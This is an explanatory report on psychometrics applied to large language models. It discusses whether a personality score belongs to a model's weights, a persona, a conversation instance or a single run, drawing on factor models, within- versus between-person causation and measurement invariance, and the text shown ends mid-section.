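# Which entity holds the measured attribute when a language model takes a psychological test

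## What a trait score is and what in a language model could have the trait

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I am the life of the party", that a respondent rates on a scale, usually from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. The best known measure the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers have recently also given these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and published the results as personality profiles.

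A researcher might ask a language model to rate the ten extraversion statements of a common 50-item test. After the researcher reverses the scale for statements like "I don't talk a lot", the ratings average 3.8 out of 5, which is the model's trait score for extraversion. The researcher then changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to tell the model to be a shy librarian, and the score falls to 1.7. When the researcher restores the old prompt and repeats the test, the score is 3.7. The weights, the fixed numbers that training produced and that every conversation with this model version shares, are the same in all three tests. It is therefore unclear what has an extraversion of 3.8.

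The numbers in this example are invented, but published studies show both effects. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 characters from films, books and other media, so one set of weights produced 406 score profiles. Scores usually vary far less when a test is repeated with the same prompt. When models played patients with eating disorders in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), most of them scored nearly the same across 50 independent attempts.

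A language model's score on a psychological test could belong to several entities. The question of which one hardly comes up with a human respondent, because the person who fills in the form can fill it in again next month. In this report, "bearer" means the entity that has the attribute a score is said to measure.

### How researchers give a model the test

The basic method is to put a statement and its answer scale in a prompt and ask the model for a number. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built each prompt from a preamble, the statement and a list of permitted answers. The preamble told the model to respond in a way that matched a short self-description, such as that of someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 such descriptions with different instructions and answer formats to get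 1,250 sets of answers from each model. Small additions to a prompt can also matter, so *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests one extra line, which asks for answers from an agent "with a coherent personality", as a separate condition.

Researchers also have to decide whether to present the statements in the same conversation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put every statement in a fresh conversation, repeated it 30 times and averaged the answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, mostly presented the statements one after another in a single conversation, so the model processed its earlier answers along with each new statement. They repeated the test with the statements in 250 different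 orders. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, pasted in each whole questionnaire at once, using 11 inventories and 22 models. According to *CAPE* (2025), most existing studies leave out the conversation history.

What a trait score can belong to depends partly on whether the test presents its statements in one conversation or in separate ones. Contreras collected 258,097 responses, each in its own conversation, so the model never rated two statements in the same conversation. One of the traits in that study, verbosity, rests on 19 statements, and a model's verbosity score averages responses from 570 separate conversations. Any one of those conversations might have had a tendency to answer the other 18 statements in a certain way, but the data contain no score for that tendency. In the sequential design of Tosato and colleagues,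 each conversation covers the whole questionnaire and produces a complete set of scores.

### How weights, prompt and chance produce an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, write the step as

$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\theta)$

where $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far, including the prompt and whatever the model has already written, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The function $f$ returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

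Suppose a language model assigns probabilities of 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 per cent to the answers 1 to 5 for "I am the life of the party". If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is 3 every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, the answer varies, and the average over many attempts approaches 3.25. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, while at 0.5 the chance of a 3 rises from 40 to about 56 per cent. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

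So the same weights and prompt can give an item score of 3 or 3.25, depending on the scoring rule. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the permitted answers by probability, which gives 3 without any random draw. Averaging over repeats, as Contreras did, gives about 3.25. For the seven models that disclose their probabilities, Contreras compared the average of the 30 sampled answers with the average calculated directly from the probabilities, and the two correlated at .999. With that many repeats, chance has almost no effect on the average. The averaged score is therefore a property of the weights and prompt together, and each individual answer is a sample used to estimate it.

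The prompt still influences the scores when chance is removed. Tosato and colleagues ran most of their tests at temperature 0 and still found that reordering the questions could shift the scores considerably. This is unsurprising given the formula, because a different order changes $x_{<t}$ at every question after the first. In a shared conversation, an early answer of 5 also becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

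### The candidates

The weights are the most obvious candidate because a company releases them under a model's name and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. If the weights hold the trait, the invented example has one respondent with three scores (3.8, 1.7 and 3.7), and the differences need an explanation.

The trait could also belong to a persona, a character with recognisable traits and values that a model adopts. Some personas, like the librarian, come from a prompt. The most familiar one, the Assistant, comes from training. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to behave as this helpful character, which users meet by default. If we count each persona as a respondent, the example has two. The Assistant took the test twice and scored 3.8 and 3.7, and the librarian took it once and scored 1.7.

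The trait could also belong to something that lasts no longer than a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a virtual instance as the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. The hardware is a poor candidate because successive replies in one conversation may come from servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, say from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length. On the virtual instance view, that conversation contains two entities. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to treat the whole conversation as one entity, the thread, even if the model behind it changes. On either view, if each of the three tests took place in its own conversation, the example has three respondents with one score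 each.

The run is a still smaller unit, one sampled sequence of output from given weights and a given prompt. A user who asks a chatbot to regenerate its reply gets a second run from the same starting text. Runs are the natural unit for anyone who thinks the random draws matter, since two runs that begin identically can diverge after a single different token. It may also be that none of these has a trait, in which case the score of 3.8 summarises some answers without measuring anything.

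Beckmann and Butlin, like most of the philosophers they discuss, ask which of these entities is a mind, if any is. Their answers don't by themselves show which entity has the trait a test measures. A thing can have a measurable tendency without having a mind, as a thermostat does, and an entity with a mind might still lack a stable level of extraversion for a questionnaire to measure.

### What published studies say about the bearer

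Descriptions of the same research can attribute a trait to different entities. The abstract of Serapio-García and colleagues' paper reports reliable and valid measurements "in the outputs of some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", which limits the claim to text produced under stated conditions. Elsewhere, the paper describes the traits as "embedded in these models". *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a Cambridge Judge Business School news item about the research, attributes the personality to the chatbots. Evidence about outputs does not automatically apply to a model's weights or to a chatbot.

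Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, tested six models at several temperatures and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores changed with temperature. Temperature is a sampling setting and is not part of the weights. If the trait changed, whatever has the trait must include the sampling process. If the trait stayed the same, the change in scores was measurement error. The phrase "traits in large language models" fits both readings.

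Fedorinina and colleagues conclude that models show coherent and fairly stable profiles, but they define "personality" as a pattern of questionnaire responses and warn against treating the profiles as "evidence that LLMs possess psychological traits in the human sense". *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) similarly studies the response patterns of deployed models and excludes inner psychological states from its scope. Ye and colleagues apply the same limit to the whole field when they use "construct", the psychologist's word for an attribute such as extraversion, to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses.

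These precautions are sensible, and they rule out reading the scores as evidence that a chatbot is secretly gloomy and narcissistic. They do not settle which entity has the trait, because a pattern of responses must still belong to something. In a smaller experiment, Fedorinina and colleagues had 15 people fill in the questionnaires and then give them to the chatbots they used regularly, in applications that remember past conversations. Each person's profile correlated positively with the chatbot's. Some of that agreement may only reflect scales on which nearly every respondent scores high or low. But if part of it comes from the remembered conversations, those profiles describe a model together with a particular user's history, and it would be misleading to attribute them to the model alone.

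Denials that language models have traits can be just as unspecific about which entity they mean. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models and concluded that the profiles come from the instruments and are "not properties of the models themselves". Someone who thinks that personas have the traits could accept the quoted phrase, but would still have to account for the response biases behind it.

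### What it takes for the test to be valid

A definition of validity shows most directly why it matters which entity has the attribute. A test is valid when it measures what it is supposed to measure. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. A mercury thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise and fall.

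On the main rival view, which the psychometrician Samuel Messick set out in 1989, validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and uses of a score. A company could then defend using extraversion scores to choose a help-desk chatbot without first establishing what has the extraversion, though it would still be assuming that something stays the same between the test and the help desk.

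The causal definition is more useful here because it requires the attribute to exist, which raises the question of what has it. *Validity and Truth*, by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, states the underlying idea that an IQ test is valid for intelligence if and only if "IQ-scores measure intelligence" is true. That sentence doesn't specify whose intelligence is measured, which is unnecessary when people take the test. For a language model, "the attribute exists" could mean that the weights contain a lasting tendency that shows up across prompts. It could also mean that the Assistant character has a level of extraversion wherever it appears, or that a state arises in one conversation and ends with it. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each requires different evidence.

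The causal condition is incomplete in the same way. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) points out that it has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the population and the circumstances. A mercury thermometer stops responding to temperature once the mercury has frozen, and researchers do not assume that an anxiety scale validated in France will work in Chile. The condition also leaves open how strong the causal link must be. If all variation in the attribute must show up in the scores, and nothing else may affect them, even the best intelligence test fails, because mood and motivation affect the result. If some variation in the attribute only has to cause some variation in the scores, almost any test passes. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), which also defends a causal account, distinguishes a procedure's potential to measure validly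 from the validity that particular scores achieve. This distinction is useful for language models, because the same questionnaire can yield scores for quite different things depending on how a researcher administers it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a member of a population of language models, a question with an obvious answer when the population is human. Ye and colleagues describe one approach that treats a single model as a whole population of respondents and another that treats each model as one individual. Serapio-García and colleagues took the first approach with their 1,250 prompt combinations. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) took the second and asked whether the Big Five captured differences among 244 models.

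The choice of bearer can determine whether the same data support a test or count against it. If personas are the bearers, a working test should produce a spread of scores across the 406 characters that Llama 3.3 70B played, since an outgoing character should score higher than a withdrawn one. If the weights are the bearer, the trait stayed constant while the scores moved, so something other than the trait caused the spread, and a critic can cite it as a sign that the test is measuring the prompt. Anyone who names a bearer must also say whether the variation lies among many bearers or within one of them as it changes. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, drew this distinction for human test-takers.

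## Causes of differences between people and causes within a person

Suppose Jane scores higher than John on an extraversion questionnaire. A psychologist might say that Jane scored higher because she is more extraverted than John, and also that her extraversion made her agree with the statement "I start conversations". The first claim is about a difference between two people, while the second is about a cause within Jane alone, though it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

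A between-entity cause is a difference among entities that produces a difference among their scores. A within-entity cause is a state of one entity that, if changed, would change that entity's score. When the entities are people, psychologists usually call these between-person and within-person causes. Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2003 that the standard statistical models of psychological testing can support claims about between-person causes but not about within-person causes. If they are right, a test could meet the causal definition of validity because differences in an attribute cause differences in people's scores, even if the attribute explains nothing about how any one person answers.

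### The factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one test of mental ability tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a single unobserved variable, general intelligence, that affects performance on all of them. Psychologists later applied the same idea to personality. People who agree with "I start conversations" also tend to agree with "I am the life of the party", and psychologists proposed that both answers depend on extraversion. In this explanation, extraversion is a latent variable, an unobserved variable that researchers include in a statistical model to explain why answers are correlated.

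Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, writes the model with one latent variable as

$E(X_{ij} \mid \theta_i) = \lambda_j \theta_i$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the score of person $i$ on item $j$, and $\theta_i$ is that person's position on the latent variable. The factor loading $\lambda_j$ is how much the expected score on item $j$ rises for each unit of $\theta$. The left-hand side is the expected score for someone at position $\theta_i$. An actual score differs from it by a residual, which combines measurement error with any influences specific to that item. In this simple form, all scores are deviations from the population average.

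Suppose extraversion and both items are scaled so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ. "I am the life of the party" has a loading of .8 and "I start conversations" has a loading of .5. Someone one unit above average in extraversion has expected scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and someone two units below average has expected scores of −1.6 and −1.0. Both expected scores depend on the same $\theta_i$, so the items correlate across people. The correlation is the product of the loadings, .8 × .5 = .40.

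The model also assumes local independence: answers to different items are unrelated among people who have the same position on the latent variable. Two thermometers that someone carries through a house will give correlated readings because some rooms are warmer than others. In rooms that are exactly 20 degrees, the readings vary only because of error, and the two thermometers' errors are unrelated. In the same way, the correlation of .40 should disappear among people who are equally extraverted. Researchers can't pick out such people directly, so they check whether the correlations among all the items have the pattern that the model implies.

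A good fit does not prove that the latent variable exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration that used people's coin tosses as their test answers. The results fit the Rasch model, a relative of the factor model for items with right and wrong answers, perfectly. Some psychologists therefore treat a factor as a convenient summary of what the answers share. Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, object that such a summary can't explain the correlations, because shared variation can't cause itself. They defend a causal reading where researchers have good reason to expect a common cause, and note that it also explains why local independence should hold. Anyone who accepts the causal reading must still say what the latent variable causes.

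### What a probability of .70 describes

For an item that people get either right or wrong, the expected score is the probability of a right answer. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of the item "2 + 2 = ..." and an imaginary man named John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below the population mean. The probability of a right answer at that level is set at .70. They describe two ways to interpret this number, which the statistician Paul Holland had distinguished in 1990.

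On the "stochastic subject" reading, the probability belongs to John. If he could attempt the item 100 times from the same starting state, he would get it right about 70 times. His sister Jane, who is one standard deviation above the mean, has her own probability of .99.

On the "repeated sampling" reading, the .70 probability of a correct answer belongs to the population of people at John's level. If a researcher repeatedly draws people at random from this population, 70 per cent of the draws will produce someone who answers correctly. No individual's answer need involve chance, since 70 per cent of these people may be certain to get the item right and the other 30 per cent certain to get it wrong. John would then belong to one of those groups, so .70 would not describe him.

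A single round of testing can't distinguish these possibilities. If 1,000 people at John's level each attempt the item once, about 700 will get it right under either interpretation. About 700 would also get it right if half of them had a .9 probability of answering correctly and the other half had a .5 probability.

A researcher who infers from the group's .70 that John's own probability is .70 has to assume local homogeneity, which means that the measurement model that fits a population also fits each of its members. The psychometricians Jules Ellis and Arnold van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this does not follow from the model's other assumptions. It is also very hard to test, because if John were asked the same question 100 times, he would remember his earlier answers. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, in their 1968 textbook on test theory, imagined brainwashing a person after each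 attempt to make the attempts independent. The proportion of right answers would then estimate that person's own probability. Since nobody can do this, Borsboom and colleagues regard the link between the population's probability and the individual's as speculative at best.

### Why a between-person model does not supply a within-person cause

Their main argument starts from a condition shared by theories of causation, that a cause and its effect must vary together, either in what actually happens or in what would have happened under other circumstances. Differences among people can satisfy this condition, because people at higher positions on the latent variable have higher expected scores. But the standard model gives each person one fixed position. If a person's position never varies, their answers can't vary with it, so the position can't cause the answers.

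One could reply that something can be a cause without changing. A column holds up a roof even if nobody ever removes it, because the roof would fall if somebody did. Similarly, Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. Borsboom and colleagues think this statement about Einstein is a comparison between people. The model contains only the positions that different people occupy, so "less intelligent" has to mean something like "at John's level of intelligence". The statement then means that Einstein outscored John because he was more intelligent than John. They add that Einstein would certainly have failed the test with the intelligence of a fruit fly. We know this because we know how humans differ from fruit flies, and it gives us no information about how Einstein's intellect worked.

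Height seems to be a cause both of differences between people and of what a single person can do. Borsboom and colleagues accept the claim that Einstein could have reached the upper shelves in the library if he had been taller. We know how to make one person taller, for instance with platform shoes, and someone who gains five centimetres this way can reach as far as a person who was already five centimetres taller. Changes in one person's height therefore lie on the same dimension as differences in height between people. The same could be true of intelligence, but the between-person model does not assume it, and a good fit to the data does not test it.

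They also imagine Einstein answering an item that asks him to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. It might still explain the answer in the way that a glass's fragility explains why it broke, although fragility is not an event in the breaking. Borsboom and colleagues consider a similar proposal, that "intelligence" is shorthand for whatever processes lead to the answer. They object that these processes probably differ from person to person. Two equally intelligent people may fail an item for different reasons, one because he has trouble remembering a series of patterns and the other because he has trouble imagining a rotation. Temperature doesn't have this problem because a thermometer reading depends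 on the same physical process every time.

Intelligence or extraversion may have an effect within a person, but studies of differences among people can't establish that effect, however often researchers replicate them.

### A simple population model can fit people with different structures

A model that describes a population need not describe the individuals in it, as the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues showed with simulations. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, 2009) describes one simulation in which each artificial person had a separate factor model with up to four factors. One person's answers over time might depend on a single latent variable and another's on three, and the loadings also differed from person to person.

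The researchers then fitted a model to the differences among these people, and one factor was enough to explain them. Most of the simulated people did not individually have a one-factor structure, and the few who did had different loadings from those in the population model. In another simulation, Molenaar estimated each person's factor score from the population model and compared it with the score from that person's own answers over time. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

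These results are possible because scores from a single occasion reflect two kinds of variation. People have different long-term averages, and on any given day each person may also be above or below their own average. In a hypothetical example from Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues, each extra cup of coffee makes everybody slightly more neurotic. John averages one cup a day and has a neuroticism score of 7, Jane averages three cups and scores 5, and Joe averages five cups and scores 3. A survey of the three would find that people who drink more coffee are less neurotic, although another cup would raise each person's score.

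Inferences from the structure within each person to the structure of differences between people can also fail. Ellen Hamaker and colleagues showed in 2007 that differences between people can have a structure of any complexity even when the same one-factor model describes every person over time. That model describes only how each person varies around their own average, so it doesn't constrain how the averages differ between people.

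Simulations show only that such mismatches can occur. To find out how common they are, researchers have to test the same people many times.

### What happens when people rate themselves every day

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *The Big Five as states*, asked 22 students to rate themselves on 30 items, all markers of the Big Five, on 90 consecutive days. For each student, the researchers correlated the items across the 90 days, so two items correlated highly if the student's ratings of them rose and fell together. They then compared the factors behind these correlations with the factors that describe differences among people.

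Borkenau and Ostendorf averaged the correlations over all the students and found factors that substantially matched the between-person factors, but the match was worse for individual students. They concluded that the Big Five are useful for describing how people change from day to day. Borsboom and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the structure within individuals differs substantially from the structure among them. The results partly support both conclusions.

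The poorer match for individuals is somewhat hard to interpret. Each student's 435 correlations among the 30 items were calculated from only 90 days of ratings, so chance must have distorted many of them. Averaging over the 22 students removes much of this noise but would also hide any real differences in structure between them. On the other hand, the researchers rotated each set of factors towards the between-person structure before comparing them, which made a good match easier to get.

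*Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* reports on later and larger samples, with 1,041 people in total, using daily questionnaires of 20 and 10 items. Five factors fitted well both between and within persons, which is good evidence that the Big Five describe ordinary daily variation. However, multilevel models like the study's usually estimate one within-person structure for everybody, so some individuals' answers could follow a different pattern even when the model fits well.

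### When a change and a difference involve the same attribute

Suppose Hank's score rises by 10 points between two occasions, and on one occasion Hank also scores 10 points higher than Jane. Borsboom and Dolan (2007), in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, ask when a researcher may attribute both gaps to the same thing. It isn't enough that the items form the same number of factors in both comparisons. Their answer is that the test must have measurement invariance across people and occasions. The general condition is

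$f(Y \mid Z = z) = f(Y \mid Z = z, X = x)$

where $Y$ stands for the answers, $Z$ for the attribute and $X$ for something else that might affect the answers, such as who is responding or on what day. The function $f$ gives the probability of each possible set of answers. The equation means that once we know someone's level of the attribute, information about $X$ doesn't help us predict the answers.

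For the factor model, Borsboom and Dolan require loadings, intercepts and residual variances to be equal across people. Equal loadings mean that a change in the attribute has the same effect on an item for everyone. An intercept is the expected score on an item when the latent variable is zero. If Hank and Jane are equally extraverted but Jane is quicker to call herself "lively", her intercept for that item is higher, and part of the gap between their scores reflects how they use the word. The residual variance is the variation in an item that the latent variable doesn't explain.

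Under measurement invariance, people can have different average levels of an attribute and change in different ways, as long as their answers depend on the attribute in the same way. Borsboom and Dolan mention that alcohol makes one of them more sociable and the other less so, but a test could still measure the same sociability in both. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, therefore distinguish invariance from ergodicity, a much stronger condition. A process is ergodic if following one person over a long period gives the same statistics as testing many people at once. If 20 per cent of people had an IQ above 115, ergodicity would require every person to score above 115 on 20 per cent of occasions. This cannot hold for any trait on which people differ stably.

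Adolf and colleagues tested this condition on three of Borkenau and Ostendorf's students, using their ratings on six adjectives for extraversion and six for agreeableness. In each comparison of two students, the best model had equal loadings but different intercepts, so the daily ratings of all three seem to have varied along the same two dimensions. A difference in level between two students is harder to interpret, because it could come partly from how they understood or used the adjectives.

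Even the finding about shared dimensions is tentative. Adolf and colleagues assumed that each student's ratings had two factors, without looking for alternatives. One student's agreeableness ratings were also not very consistent with one another. For that student, some of the statistical criteria suggested that a bad-tempered day changed the agreeableness ratings in a way the agreeableness factor could not explain. If so, the ratings measured mood as well as agreeableness.

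### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues classify constructs by how variation among people relates to variation within a person. A locally homogeneous construct has the same structure in every individual as in the population. Arousal may be an example, since a person could differ between a sleepy morning and a tense afternoon on the same dimension on which people differ from each other at noon. If so, a researcher could treat arousal as a cause of both differences between people and changes within a person.

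A construct is locally heterogeneous when it has a clear structure across people but different structures within different individuals. For example, psychological distress may rise and fall as a whole in some people, while in others its parts change separately. A questionnaire could still rank these people by their distress, but no single account of how distress works within a person would apply to all of them.

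A locally irrelevant construct varies between people but stays nearly constant within each person. General intelligence is a plausible example, at least in adults over short periods. If a person's level doesn't change, most of the variation in their repeated answers is error, and their answers to different items should be almost uncorrelated over time. The construct may explain why some people score higher than others, but not why one person's score changes.

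Psychologists often treat the Big Five as stable traits, which would make them locally irrelevant. Borsboom and colleagues note that the ratings from Borkenau and Ostendorf's students seem to contradict this, since a student's ratings varied together from day to day. But the students were describing their current state, and a person can be unusually sociable one day without having become more extraverted in general. Whether daily extraversion and trait extraversion are the same attribute depends on the kind of invariance that Borsboom and Dolan describe.

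If a construct is locally irrelevant, it is not obvious what has the attribute. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that the latent variable is a property of the population, not of any individual, although processes within individuals give rise to it. They admit that psychologists can't say with enough certainty which constructs belong to which kind, which they call slightly embarrassing for the field. They blame a century in which researchers mostly compared people with each other and assumed that the results applied to each person.

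### Weinberger's objection and Borsboom's reply

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that a purely between-person cause is impossible. As Borsboom reports it, the argument uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which a cause in a population must also be a cause in at least one part of that population. Weinberger applies this to individuals, so the variable must make a difference for at least one person. Anyone who says that variation in general intelligence causes variation in IQ scores is then committed to a claim like "if we changed John's intelligence, his scores would change as the model predicts". Only locally homogeneous constructs could meet this demand.

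Pearl writes $do(\theta = 0)$ for an intervention that sets the variable $\theta$ to 0, rather than an observation that it is 0. If the factor model is causal, John's expected score should be the same whether his position on the latent variable is set to 0 or observed to be 0. Weinberger compares this with an experiment on smoking, in which the only way to change whether John smokes is to change John. Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is unlike smoking because it is relative to other people. If the latent variable has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John's position is 1" means only that 84 per cent of the population is below him.

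We could move John from 1 to 0 either by reducing his intelligence or by leaving him alone and changing the population until its mean rises from 0 to 1. In the second case, if the standard deviation stays the same, his new position is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. Borsboom compares this with the cyclist Vincenzo Nibali, who wore the yellow jersey because he finished first in the 2014 Tour de France. Nibali would not have won it if he had finished second, but that could have happened without him riding any slower, if somebody else had ridden faster. In Borsboom's view, a causal claim about John's position therefore doesn't commit anyone to a claim about what would happen if John himself changed.

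As Borsboom acknowledges, the reply works only if John's test score is also relative. If John answers 40 items correctly, he will still answer 40 correctly after the population changes, and only his standing among the others will be lower. This may be enough to show that a between-person cause is consistent with Pearl's theory, but it doesn't explain why John gave any of his answers, which is what most people mean to explain when they say that his intelligence caused his score.

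Borsboom himself calls the pure between-person reading "unsatisfying" and thinks it can't support common ways of using the Big Five or general intelligence. Researchers who study antidepressants, for example, want to know whether a drug changes the patient. A patient would gain little from becoming less depressed than average because everyone else had become more depressed. Borsboom and Weinberger both think that psychologists usually need within-person causes, but they disagree about whether a causal reading of the model logically requires them.

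### Finding out whether an attribute is a cause within a person

A within-person claim needs evidence about what happens when one person's attribute changes. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, keeps the causal part of the definition of validity as a minimal condition for measurement and understands causation in terms of interventions. On this view, extraversion causes a score if some intervention would change the score solely by changing extraversion.

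The last requirement is the difficult one. Van Bork and colleagues mention drinking a lot of alcohol as a possible intervention on intelligence. A drunk person would probably do worse on an IQ test, but the alcohol might have lowered the person's intelligence or affected the answers directly, for example by making the questions hard to read. Since researchers only observe intelligence through the answers, they can't tell from the lower score which happened.

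It may also be unclear what the intervention should change. Eronen gives the example of impaired concentration, a symptom that questionnaires for mental disorders often include. Patients may use the phrase to mean a mental blank, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. If a treatment stops the intrusive thoughts and the score falls, the score fell because the intrusive thoughts stopped, and it may not measure any single state of impaired concentration.

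Factor analysis can't settle this, because different causal structures can produce the same correlations. Eronen points to a theory of intelligence in which separate mental abilities strengthen one another as a person develops. Scores on different ability tests would then correlate without a common cause. A researcher who found one factor in such data and tried to raise general intelligence would be trying to raise something that doesn't exist, although training a particular ability might still improve several scores.

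For a language model, the same question applies separately to each entity that might hold the attribute. Does the attribute only explain differences among such entities, or would changing it in one of them also change that entity's score?

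## The view that the weights have the trait

People who choose a model for a help desk, or who complain that a new version is colder than the old one, are mostly comparing sets of weights, since the weights are what changes between releases. If personality tests should help with such comparisons, it makes sense to treat the weights as having the trait.

Developers also try to train traits into the weights. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes training that builds in traits, values and manner so that the same persona underlies every conversation. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, fine-tuned three models with public weights, which means they trained them further on a smaller set of examples, to give them 11 personas, including a humorous one and a malevolent one. According to Lambert, who worked on the study, models that had their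 character from a system prompt dropped it easily when told to break out of character, while the fine-tuned models kept showing it.

Some tendencies persist when the prompt changes. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same five personas and had the 25 combinations judge how well one another's answers fitted a stated set of values. The persona explained most of the variation in the scores, but the underlying model explained about a fifth. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) gives the Claude models' support for animal welfare as an example of a preference that seems to belong to a whole model, though he thinks such preferences are rare.

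A one-line prompt about a shy librarian can move an extraversion score from 3.8 to 1.7, so it is still unclear what a trait of the weights would be. Such a trait can be defined precisely in at least two ways.

### The trait as an average score

One definition takes the average over many prompts and runs:

$T_D(w) = \sum_c D(c)\, E[S \mid w, c]$

Here $w$ is the set of weights, $c$ is a prompt and $S$ is the trait score. $E[S \mid w, c]$ is the expected score over runs of those weights with that prompt. $D(c)$ is the share of prompt $c$ in a stated distribution of prompts, $D$. The trait $T_D(w)$ is then a single number for each set of weights.

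The subscript $D$ matters a great deal. Suppose there are only two prompts, the default one and the shy librarian, and two models with these invented scores:

| | Default prompt | Librarian prompt | Average if 90% of prompts are default | Average if 50% are default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Model B | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.35 | 3.15 |

Model A is more extraverted than model B in the first mix of prompts and less so in the second. The order switches when the default prompt makes up exactly 75 per cent of the mix. Neither set of weights determines which mix is right.

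This need not defeat the view. A car's fuel consumption also depends on how people drive it, and one car may use less fuel than another in town but more on the motorway. Regulators deal with this by publishing a standard driving cycle, and we still think of the result as a fact about the car. Chang and colleagues take a similar approach to ranking models by values. Their main ranking averages over 1,000 scenarios taken from questions on Reddit, and readers who doubt these scenarios are the right ones can substitute others.

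Using the prompts that people actually send avoids the arbitrary choice, but it means the trait can change while the weights stay the same. If a chain of libraries adopted model A and gave it the librarian prompt, model A's average extraversion would fall. A fixed standard set of prompts prevents this, but the trait is then extraversion relative to that set, and a company whose customers write quite different prompts may learn little from it.

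### The trait as a pattern of responses

Personality psychologists have faced a similar difficulty with people, who are talkative in some situations and quiet in others. In 1995 Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality appears as stable if-then patterns. One child may become aggressive if other children tease him but stay calm if an adult scolds him, while another child does the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average and still have different personalities.

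Applied to language models, this makes the trait the whole function from prompts to scores:

$R_w: c \mapsto P(S \mid w, c)$

For each prompt $c$, the function gives the probability of every possible score. If we ignore differences between runs, model A's trait in the example would be "3.8 with the default prompt, 1.7 with the librarian prompt". The librarian score is now part of the trait, so it is no longer a problem for the claim that the weights have a stable trait. This definition also avoids the need to choose a distribution of prompts.

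In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of states, meaning how often a person is at each level of, say, extraversion over a couple of weeks. This falls between the average and the if-then pattern, because it keeps the spread that an average discards but doesn't record which situation produced which state. A model that scored 1.7 by default and 3.8 as a librarian would have the same distribution as model A in an equal mix of the two prompts, though users could easily tell the two models apart. Since the distribution depends on how often each prompt occurs, Fleeson's version also requires a choice of $D$, as the average does.

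The if-then pattern rarely lets us say that one model is more extraverted than another. Model A scores higher with one prompt and lower with the other, and with millions of possible prompts, the order of almost any two models will reverse somewhere. The pattern may also explain nothing. Saying that model A's pattern includes a score of 1.7 for librarians doesn't explain why it scored 1.7 as a librarian. The pattern is informative only if it is regular enough for a researcher to learn it from some prompts and predict the scores for others.

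### Objections to treating the model as the bearer

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to the thread rather than the abstract model. Beckmann and Butlin attribute three reasons to him. He is asking which entity we converse with, so each reason needs checking again before it is applied to test scores.

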